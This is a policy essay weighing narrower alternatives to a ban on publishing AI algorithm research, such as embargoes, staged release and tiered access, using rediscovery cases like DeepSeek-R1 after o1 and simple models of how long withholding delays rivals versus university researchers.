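# Narrower alternatives to banning publication of AI algorithms

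## What a publication ban would cover and what a narrower rule must do

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data. Engineers choose a learning procedure and run it on many specialised chips to produce a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers the procedure sets. Researchers call that procedure, and the many smaller procedures inside it, algorithms. Universities and companies publish thousands of papers a year on how to improve these algorithms, and most of the papers are free to read.

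Some people who fear a catastrophe from more capable AI want to make it illegal to publish papers that improve AI algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its simplest form, this would be a blanket ban on publishing any research that improves general AI algorithms or their efficiency, whatever its scale or use. Four other rules would be narrower. An embargo would hold back a finished paper for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Under pre-publication review, someone other than the authors would check a paper for dangerous content before it appears. A third rule would withhold only the recipes for the largest training runs. Under tiered access, authors would release a result in parts and open the sensitive parts only to approved people or on controlled premises.

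### What an algorithm paper contains

Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* describes the usual AI research project. Scientists train a model with familiar techniques but change something, such as the training process or the architecture (the layout of the network). They test the model on standard tasks like reading comprehension or image recognition and compare it with similar models. Then they write a paper describing the change, giving some reason why it works and reporting the scores.

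Finding out which change helps is expensive, because a team may try many that do nothing and every trial uses chip time. A reader of the paper can skip those trials. Shevlane also points out that AI scientists build the things they study, and that onlookers can use them. So one published improvement makes a given capability cheaper for everyone who can read the paper and has some chips.

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given level of AI performance with less computation. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the required computation falls. For example, if training a model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP last year and training an equally good one takes 3 × 10^23 this year, the gain is three. A single method can also have a compute-equivalent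 gain. The estimate for the transformer, the architecture that a 2017 paper introduced and that today's language models use, is 7.2.

Knowing about the transformer isn't enough to rebuild a particular model, though. That also takes the training recipe, the full set of choices behind a run: data, architecture, settings, schedule, hardware arrangement and later fine-tuning. Article II of the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists many of these ingredients, including architectures, optimizers (the rules for adjusting the model's numbers during training), ways of cutting text into units, the selection and generation of data, and strategies for splitting the work across chips. A team that knows the published architecture still lacks the recipe if it doesn't know which web pages to throw out or how to keep ten thousand chips in step.

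Researchers in adjacent science also read these papers. Adjacent science is research that uses or builds on these methods without aiming at more capable general AI, in fields such as statistics, neuroscience, computational biology or AI safety. A biologist who trains a small transformer on protein sequences is doing adjacent science, but she may also invent a capability-relevant method, meaning one that would materially help someone build a more capable general system. Much of the difficulty in drafting a rule comes from cases like this.

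### How fast the price falls

Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. The older estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates it as efficiency doubling every eight months, or 2.83 times a year, with a cumulative gain of 22,000-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach. AI models reach full marks on standard tests within months or years, so no single test covers a long stretch of time. The paper therefore fits one statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests. Each AI model gets a capability C, and each test gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, so an AI model whose capability equals the test's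 difficulty should score 50 percent. With every model on one scale, the paper could estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability fell. The central estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. At the frontier of algorithmic quality, the estimate is about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. A factor of 1 would mean no progress at all, so the sixfold estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

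A higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates a halt to advanced AI and where Yudkowsky and Soares both work. In December 2025, its Technical Governance Team estimated that *catch-up progress*, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some developer has already reached, was 16 to 60 times a year. This is the most relevant of these figures because a secrecy rule would try to slow developers who are catching up, though it comes from advocates of a ban.

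### What the proposals would forbid

Yudkowsky and Soares write that it should not be legal for people "to continue publishing research into more efficient and ...". Transformer's *Book Review* quotes the line and calls their book's remedies draconian. They would also put every cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips under an international monitor.

*Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that one paper in 2017 set off the whole development of large language models by describing a method that made training practical on specialised commercial chips. It warns that if further papers bring powerful AI within reach of consumer hardware, any remaining controls will have to become onerous and will still fail sooner. It grants that no law can stop scientists from thinking in private, and that some may share results underground. But it estimates that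 a ban on publishing would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. It offers no data for that percentage, though it is easier to believe that a ban would deter research, since academic jobs and grants depend heavily on publication.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into treaty language. Its four authors all work at MIRI, and it appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress, possibly for decades, toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

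Article IV of their draft limits the size of training runs:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement prohibits training. The line sits a little below DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run in advance and hand over code and data for inspection. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only techniques from an official whitelist.
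- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The coalition's technical body may grant exceptions, even above the highest compute limit, for applications such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Article VIII deals with research. It restricts four kinds of work:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed;
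- methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or for dodging the FLOP thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division then sorts all restricted research into two classes, *Controlled* and *Banned*. Governments must monitor Controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They must prevent Banned research, and nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

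Article VIII therefore covers much more than publication. A company that finds a much better optimizer and secretly uses it in-house would break the rules if the division had classed that line of work as Banned. Still, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, reasoning that most researchers want to stay employed and within the law.

Work on specific applications is exempt, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The corresponding text on the book's website (If Anyone Builds It, *Article VIII*) has no such exemption. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capability or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, and it adds a restriction on research into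 kinds of AI other than machine learning. Much of the remaining wording is the same. A group that speeds up the training of its protein models with a better optimizer could argue that the draft allows its work, but it would have hardly any basis for arguing this under the website's text, which is much closer to a blanket ban.

The drafters acknowledge that they haven't settled which research the ban should cover. When a reader asked what category of research could work, one replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII. The text allows the technical body to redraw the definitions as conditions change, and its head can make urgent changes at once, for thirty days, before the American and Chinese members of its council have to agree. Enforcement is also unsettled. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft,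 Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the proposed mix of interviews, whistleblowers, embedded auditors and intelligence work as a kitchen-sink approach.

### The case for a blanket ban

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as cap the size of training runs, because capability comes from both compute and algorithms, and limiting one still allows the other to advance. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), defin​es "algorithmic improvement" in much the same terms but does not restrict research. It would initially prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Governments would meet at least once a year to review the prohibition threshold, which is expected to need lowering as methods improve.

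The weakness of that approach is that the caps would eventually have to fall to a level nobody monitors. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today is at the edge of what Scher and colleagues would allow. If algorithms improve at a steady rate, it is simple to calculate how long it will take until an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP is enough.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for 10^24 to shrink to 10^22 FLOP |
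|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6x | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, top of range | 50x | 1.2 years |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16x to 60x | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored is 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. They estimate that these chips would need two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP and about a week for one of 10^22. If the caps were repeatedly lowered to compensate for better algorithms, they would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

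They also worry that progress sometimes comes in jumps, and that the next one may arrive with little warning. The transformer alone brought a gain of 7.2, which amounts to nearly two years of progress at the older rate. They worry too that some other approach to AI might need far less computation than today's methods, in which case caps on compute would miss it.

All of that supports restricting research in some way. The argument for a *blanket* rule also rests partly on the way small improvements add up. If ten papers each cut the compute needed for a given result by a tenth, and the savings combine, the total reduction is about 65 percent, close to a full year of progress at the older rate. A reviewer judging the papers one at a time would probably approve all ten, and each approval would be correct for that paper considered alone.

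*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers some evidence against this. It concludes that much of the measured gain may come from growth in computing power rather than from many separate innovations. Some methods save proportionally more compute in larger runs, and the compute behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so measured efficiency can keep rising for a while even if nobody discovers anything. If that is right, the small papers matter less than the yearly averages suggest, and the table overstates how much small runs gain. The case for a narrow rule aimed at a few important methods would then be stronger, provided someone can recognise those methods before they are public.

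The other argument is that every exemption gives authors a reason to present their work as exempt. A general training method looks application-specific if it is tested on protein data and submitted to a biology journal, even though its code can also be used in a language model. Officials would have to judge, for each paper, what "materially" advances superintelligence or counts as a "general" capability, in disputes with authors who know the subject better than they do. A blanket ban would still require someone to define a general AI algorithm, but it would leave fewer boundaries to dispute, and authors would gain little by relabelling their work.

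This is a serious argument, and I don't think the narrower options can simply wave it away.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless exempt applications. They hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", and they accept that the exemption will lead to disputes over what counts as an application.

### Three questions for every option

*How long does the rule delay a capable rival?* A capable rival is a well-funded company or a state with its own researchers and chips. Withholding a paper slows diffusion, the spread of a method from those who found it to others able to use it. It does not prevent independent rediscovery, in which others find the method themselves, although that may take large experiments. Rivals can also make up for missing methods with more computation. At threefold progress a year, a developer who lacks the past year's methods needs three times as much. The leads are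 also short. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

One test of a publication rule is how much adjacent science it holds back. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and think that a few hundred people are critical to work at frontier scale, the amount of computation used to build the most capable models of the day. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A rule that restricts all of them in order to slow the few hundred would hold back a lot of other research, even without counting the biologists and statisticians who never attend.

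*What does it take to run?* Officials have to read the papers, hear appeals, keep secrets and catch people who cheat, and they will sometimes block harmless papers and let dangerous ones through. A compulsory scheme also needs legal authority. In the United States that may mean prior restraint, a legal order that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Scher considers it still unclear whether the Constitution allows such bans on research.

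## How withheld methods spread, and whom withholding slows

If a laboratory finds a better training method and publishes nothing about it, its competitors can still hire someone who knows the method, steal it, work it out from the model the laboratory releases, or find it themselves. Restricting publication delays a rival only until the first of these attempts succeeds.

### Four routes around a missing paper

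Researchers leave much of what they know unwritten. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection*, an article for lawyers, lists what a competitor can learn by hiring a senior machine learning engineer, including which approaches failed and why, which data sources were noisy, and which test best predicts how a system will perform in practice. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner can identify specifically, and a company that described its failed experiments in court would reveal them to the competitor. The engineer can also describe an architecture and its known problems to an AI model and get a working approximation. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a rival.

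A publication rule doesn't stop employees from taking methods to a new employer without publishing them. It might even lead more people to change jobs. If companies can no longer read about each other's methods, hiring becomes the main lawful way to learn them, and companies will pay more for people who know them.

A publication rule also cannot prevent theft. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions, without reaching the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Such discussions are useful to a thief because engineers may explain in a paragraph what the code leaves obscure. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay arguing that AI secrets need military-grade protection, claims that on the current course the leading Chinese laboratories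 will be in San Francisco and London. That is rhetoric, but its practical point is sound. Withholding a paper does little against a state that can read the company's messages, and only better security helps against that.

Outsiders can also study the product. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, which copies some of the capability without necessarily revealing the method. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, a law firm's advice to developers, warns that competitors are getting better at reverse-engineering closed systems and that the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act can also undermine secrecy. AI systems now help with reverse-engineering. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from the measurement organisations METR and Epoch AI, on which AI models reimplement complex existing software,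 sometimes thousands of lines long. A training method is harder to recover than a program, though, because many different methods could have produced the same model.

Rivals can sometimes start work on a withheld method once they know its name. Two days before OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, news broke that the model used a method called recurrent depth. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, explains that the method passes information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, so the model can do more computation steps without more parameters. Academics had for years studied the broader idea of reasoning in numbers instead of words, so a rival who read the news knew which published work to take up, though not which settings OpenAI had used. A publication rule could have blocked a technical paper on Astra, but to keep rivals from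 learning which method it used, the rule would also have had to cover the press and the product.

A withheld method can also spread without a leak, when another laboratory discovers it independently. A publication rule has some effect on this rediscovery, depending on how broad the rule is. Laboratories often make the same discovery at about the same time because they have read the same papers. Withholding a single result leaves those papers available, so others can still rediscover it. A blanket ban would stop the supply of new papers and should slow rediscovery more, but it would also slow everyone else who uses them.

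### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known recent case of rediscovery began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview. Earlier language models mostly answered straight away, while o1 first wrote out long reasoning, called a chain of thought. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model, GPT-4o.

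OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. OpenAI published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think, but it did not publish the algorithm, the tasks or the rewards. It also showed users summaries of the model's chains of thought instead of the raw text, and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

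DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, it released DeepSeek-R1 with a paper on how it had trained the model. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that DeepSeek used the permissive MIT licence and included six smaller models distilled from R1, and that this release put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any single American laboratory.

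DeepSeek's paper described a simple method. The company started from a language model it already had and gave it problems, many in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization*, compared each answer's reward with the average for its group and made above-average answers more likely. Nobody had to write examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0 percent on the same AIME, up from 15.6 percent before this training.

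R1 needed more work than R1-Zero, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning, then trained on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent, against 79.2 for a later version of o1. The paper also reported that scoring each step of the reasoning separately had failed for DeepSeek, as had the kind of tree search that game-playing programs use. Knowledge like this normally leaves a company only when an engineer who has it changes jobs.

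DeepSeek, a capable company without access to OpenAI's paper, had a comparable model and a working method within 130 days of o1's announcement. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported similar results from its own reinforcement learning in the same week as DeepSeek. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since two companies reached such similar methods.

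But 130 days isn't a measurement of how long rediscovery takes:

- OpenAI had the method before it announced o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal project called Q* that could solve some mathematics problems. If o1 grew out of that project, OpenAI kept the method from its rivals for more than a year.
- DeepSeek may also have started early. It had published group relative policy optimization in February 2024, seven months before o1.
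- The announcement was itself a large hint. It told rivals that reinforcement learning worked at scale and roughly how much there was to gain. A laboratory that released neither a model nor a paper might keep its lead for longer.
- DeepSeek may have learned something from OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation from its models. DeepSeek later denied having done this on purpose for R1, but acknowledged that the web pages used for its base model contained text that OpenAI's models had written.
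- OpenAI has never published o1's full training method, so nobody outside can check how closely the two match.

DeepSeek is also only one case, and it is famous because DeepSeek was fast. Methods that no outsider has rediscovered don't appear in the record.

OpenAI's secret lasted only until DeepSeek found a substitute and chose to publish it. Any university group could then read the method. A method that ten laboratories rediscover stays unpublished only if all ten withhold it, and a rule that binds only American companies can't stop a Chinese company from publishing.

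### How far open models trail

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers set by training. Since many developers release such models, their lag behind the best closed models seems a convenient measure of how fast methods spread. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. According to Commey's account of a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, leading open-weight systems trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025.

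Four months is close to the interval between o1 and R1, but the open-weight lag is only a rough proxy for the lag in methods. It is measured between releases, and the leader usually has its method well before release, so the lag can understate how long a secret lasts. It can also overstate how long, because a competitor may know a method for months before its own model is ready. Some open-weight developers catch up by distillation and never learn the method, and others may use more computation or find a different method that works as well. The figure also leaves out the strongest closed rivals. If Google works out how an OpenAI model was trained and uses this in its next closed model, the open-weight lag doesn't change.

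The institute's cyber figures also have weaknesses. The earlier range comes from internal evaluations without a public breakdown by model, and the evidence on longer tasks covers only a few simulated networks. Together, the numbers suggest that a well-equipped follower needs months rather than years to catch up. If algorithms improve threefold a year, such a follower could make up for four months of missing methods with about 44 percent more computation.

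### What theory predicts about who is delayed

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that sharing code and research would mostly do good in the short run, by spreading useful technology and speeding up innovation. He worried more about the period when developers approach machine superintelligence. Open research then keeps competitors close together, and only a developer with a long lead can stop to check its system for safety without losing its place. He saw more benefit in being open about safety techniques and a developer's goals, and he recognised that openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the technology.

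In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They argued that publication gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and more if they are good at using it. Defenders benefit if they have the resources to look for a fix, an effective fix exists, and they can deploy it widely. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more because a company can write a patch and send it to every customer. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against adopting the norms of computer security too readily, since many harms from AI have no patch.

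Commey builds a mathematical model around what attackers would obtain anyway. In it, a laboratory already has a powerful AI model and must choose how to release it. The laboratory can keep control over access, give selected defenders a copy before releasing it to everyone, or publish the weights at once, with or without default safeguards. The choice affects sophisticated adversaries such as states, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and scattered defenders.

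If the laboratory restricts access, adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Each rate is constant over time, so the average wait is 1/λ. When there are separate routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, suppose a state would need two years on average to steal a substitute and one year to develop it. The rates are 0.5 and 1 a year, which total 1.5, so the average wait for whichever comes first is eight months.

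The main result is that, with later years counting for less, restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. In a second formula, immediate release of a capability worth q to a group raises the group's expected benefit at time t by q × e^(−λt), where e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still be waiting for it.

The same formula works as a rough guide for methods. If a rival company would take four months on average to rediscover a method and a university group would take two years, then after one year without publication the rival has a 95 percent chance of having it and the university group has a 39 percent chance. Publication therefore raises the rival's chance by 5 percentage points and the university group's by 61. A publication ban mostly holds back the university group, which is a bad trade if that group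 is studying proteins.

The result can reverse when a method is worth much more to one group than to the other. In one of Commey's examples, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as defenders but values the capability five times as much. Release then adds slightly more value for the adversary than for defenders after a year (0.68 against 0.61). Some AI methods probably fit this pattern. A technique that is useful only on ten thousand chips is worth a lot to a large company and almost nothing to a biology department, so withholding it does the biologists little harm.

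Commey also calculates when a head start helps defenders. It helps only if they put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before public release. If defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months, a one-year head start works only about 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited one would work barely more often, in one case out of nine.

Restriction stops opportunistic attackers, who have few substitutes, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so none of this shows that release is best. Commey compared the policies at 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Publishing weights with safeguards did best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the values and are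 not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access did best in 32.3 percent of combinations with wider ranges and 7.7 percent with narrower ones. Nobody has measured the two rates that matter most, λ_S and λ_D.

The model describes the release of a finished AI system, and only part of it carries over to methods. The comparison of waiting times carries over because it applies to anything a group can obtain by another route. The policies carry over less well. A company that hosts an AI system can monitor its users and cut them off, but it can't do this to someone who has read a paper. Using a method also requires chips, data and engineers. Hardware needs matter even for finished systems. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run its Kimi K3, whose weights anyone may download.

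Two of the assumptions in Commey's model fit methods especially badly. The model treats access as all or nothing, but o1 showed how much a rival can gain just from knowing that something works. The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, and it rules out events that supply everyone at once, such as the publication of DeepSeek's paper.

### The leader keeps its own methods

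A ban on publication leaves a company free to use whatever it finds, so critics can object that withholding doesn't slow the leading company and only widens its advantage. If the danger comes from the world's most capable system, and the leader will build it, delaying everyone else doesn't reduce the danger. Some companies would welcome such a rule, since it would legally require them to keep secrets they already keep for profit.

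The objection is slightly overstated, because the leader also learns from published papers. OpenAI built its language models on the transformer, which Google researchers had published, and a rule that stopped everyone from publishing would deprive the leader of the next such idea. But a company with thousands of researchers would lose less than a university would, so the gap between them would still grow. To slow the leader directly, a rule has to limit its research or computation, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would.

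Bostrom's argument about racing is the better reply. If followers are further behind, the leader has less reason to hurry and more time to test its systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes a related point with a mathematical model of competing AI teams. In the model, the danger tends to increase when there are more teams and when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because they cut back on safety to win.

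The reply works only if the leader spends its extra time on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, polled about a hundred people at a talk by a show of hands. About 40 percent of them worked at leading AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was that the first company to fully automate its AI research would lead by about three months and would give up a third of that lead for safety. If that share stayed the same, doubling the lead would add one month for safety. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it suggests that the company would use most of a longer lead to stay ahead.

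A long lead for one company, even a careful one, also does little to make other developers' models safer. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argued that because frontier developers now span several countries, the world is only as safe as the least safe model.

Kokotajlo's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, recommends openness. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a response to the plan, adds that such openness would greatly simplify the governance of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue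 the goals people intend. At present, outside evaluators have to justify each piece of information they want to make public.

This is a good argument for openness, but it depends on the rest of the plan. The plan includes a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists a prohibition on rapid, automated AI progress among its principles. Without those limits, followers could use the published methods to catch up and then race past the leader. Even with them, better public methods would reduce the computation that a secret project needs, the problem that led Scher and colleagues to propose restricting research.

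### When AI systems do the research

All the intervals above come from a time when people did most of the rediscovering, but this is changing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports results on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve an existing open-weight model with further training. The best score was 9.9 percent in September 2025 and 23.2 percent in March 2026. By August 2026 it was 44.7 percent, from Locus, a system Intology built around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Without Locus, Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent. Given more computation, Locus also produced models that collectively beat the official instruction-following version of Qwen3-1.7B, which its human developers had trained.

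The benchmark's creators verified Intology's results, but the model was small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and an agent can score well by applying methods that are already public. The benchmark is better evidence of how quickly AI can reconstruct parts of a training recipe than of whether it can find an unpublished algorithm. Reconstructing the recipe may be most of what a follower needs to do.

Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said in a talk released on 13 November 2026 that secrecy would become a less effective defence, according to ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？* (roughly, "Will hiding technology stop working in the age of AI?"). The article argues that a competitor with capable AI won't need to steal a technique if its systems can arrive at the same one, and adds that AI has already reached some unpublished scientific findings unaided. John Marsh, a trade secrets attorney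 quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), similarly expects AI to make more information too easy to obtain to count as a secret.

Automation will shorten some intervals more than others. An AI system can propose a hundred changes to a training method in an afternoon, but someone still has to pay for the runs that show which ones work at scale. Rivals with plenty of chips will benefit most, and university groups much less. In Commey's terms, λ_S would rise faster than λ_D, so withholding would delay the targeted rivals less while still holding back everyone else.

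The leader's own research would speed up as well. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If he is right, a three-month lead could contain as much progress as a year does now. A short delay might then matter more to the balance between companies, even though rivals would need less time to rediscover any given method.

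## Delaying publication

An embargo is the mildest of the narrower options because it delays a result by some months instead of withholding it. Physicists, computer security researchers and AI companies have all tried embargoes, for different reasons.

### Setting the clock

A *fixed embargo* lasts for a set period, such as six months. It has to start on a date that officials can check, which rules out the date of discovery. The simplest choice is the day the authors deposit the finished paper with a registry. The embargo then runs during peer review, whereas one that began when a journal or conference accepted the paper would add to the months already spent in review. If officials could extend the embargo at will, its length would no longer be fixed, so the rule should allow either no extension or a single one, granted by an outside body that gives its reasons in writing.

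A *conditional embargo* ends when a defence or safeguard is ready. It runs from the day the authors notify the people who have to build it. Those people may ask for more time, but they shouldn't be able to grant it to themselves, because secrecy also reduces the pressure on them to finish. A conditional embargo therefore needs a final date on which the paper is published even if the defence isn't ready.

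It is hard to say what would count as a defence against a better training method, and Shevlane and Dafoe's warning that many harms from AI have no patch applies here. But the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues contains something like a patch, a cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs. If a new method cut the necessary computation to a third, regulators could use the embargo to lower the cap to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and arrange inspections of the additional sites.

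*Staged release* means publishing a result in pieces. Researchers might first publish the claim and the test scores, then the method, and finally the code and the trained model. Each release begins a waiting period before the next, and whoever holds the remaining material decides whether to extend it. Companies often launch AI models this way. IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow* describes how OpenAI first opened that model to roughly 20 organisations in 2026. Staged release differs from tiered access because everyone eventually gets all the material.

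Scientists get credit largely for being first, so any delay threatens that credit unless the rule protects their date. In a staged release, the first piece establishes priority. For the other two designs, a registry can protect the date without reading the paper. The author computes a *hash* of the paper, a short string of characters that changes if a single word changes, and publishes it on the day of deposit. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once the paper appears, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed on that day. The French Academy of Sciences has long offered a paper version of this, storing sealed envelopes for scientists who want to prove a date later.

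A second team may deposit the same method during the embargo. If the registry tells the team about the earlier deposit, the team learns that another group also thought the method worth reporting. If it doesn't, the two groups wait out separate embargoes. The best rule is probably to end every embargo on a method once the method is public anywhere, and to give credit by date of deposit. Otherwise an American author might have to keep quiet while a foreign group publishes the same idea.

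### How much time an embargo gains

If an embargo covered every useful new method and nobody found a way around it, a rival six months behind would need about 1.7 (3^0.5) times as much computation for the same result, assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year. At sixfold progress, the factor would be about 2.4. The factor for a single method may be very different, since most methods save little computation and a few, like the transformer, save a lot.

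Few secrets last for their full term, however. Let r be the constant yearly rate at which a rival obtains the method through rediscovery or leakage, like λ_S in Commey's model. The chance that the rival is still waiting after t years is again e^(−rt), but publication now ends the wait after D years. Adding up the chance of still waiting over every moment from 0 to D gives

expected delay = (1 − e^(−rD)) / r.

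A rival with r = 2 would take six months on average if the paper never appeared, somewhat longer than the 130 days DeepSeek took after o1. The table compares this rival with a university group that would take two years on average (r = 0.5).

| Length of embargo | Expected delay, rival (r = 2) | Expected delay, university group (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 1 year | 5.2 months | 9.4 months |
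| 2 years | 5.9 months | 15.2 months |
| No end date | 6 months | 24 months |

A six-month embargo delays the rival by under four months on average. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that delay is worth about 1.4 times the computation, rather than the 1.7 times that a full six months would be worth. Extending the embargo from one year to two delays the rival by only about three more weeks, because the rival has an 86 percent chance of already having the method by the end of the first year. The extension delays the university group by almost six more months, and a biologist who would never have found the method herself by the whole extra year.

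Long embargoes look much better if r is lower. Against a rival with r = 0.5, a two-year embargo gains 15 months, worth about four times the computation if progress is threefold a year. Some methods may have an r this low, especially those that take very large experiments to find and that outsiders have not heard of. But reducing r often helps more than lengthening the embargo. With a one-year embargo at r = 2, doubling the length adds 0.7 months, while halving r, for instance through better security, adds 2.4.

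The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. If every rival needs at least two months to repeat the experiments, a two-month embargo delays them all by the full two months, so the formula underestimates the delay from short embargoes. The rate can also jump after an announcement like the one for o1, so an author who announces a result but withholds the paper may get less delay than the formula predicts.

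### Fission papers in wartime

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that uranium fission might make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues to hold back their measurements of how many neutrons each fission releases, since enough neutrons would allow a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published that spring. The American groups then published as well.

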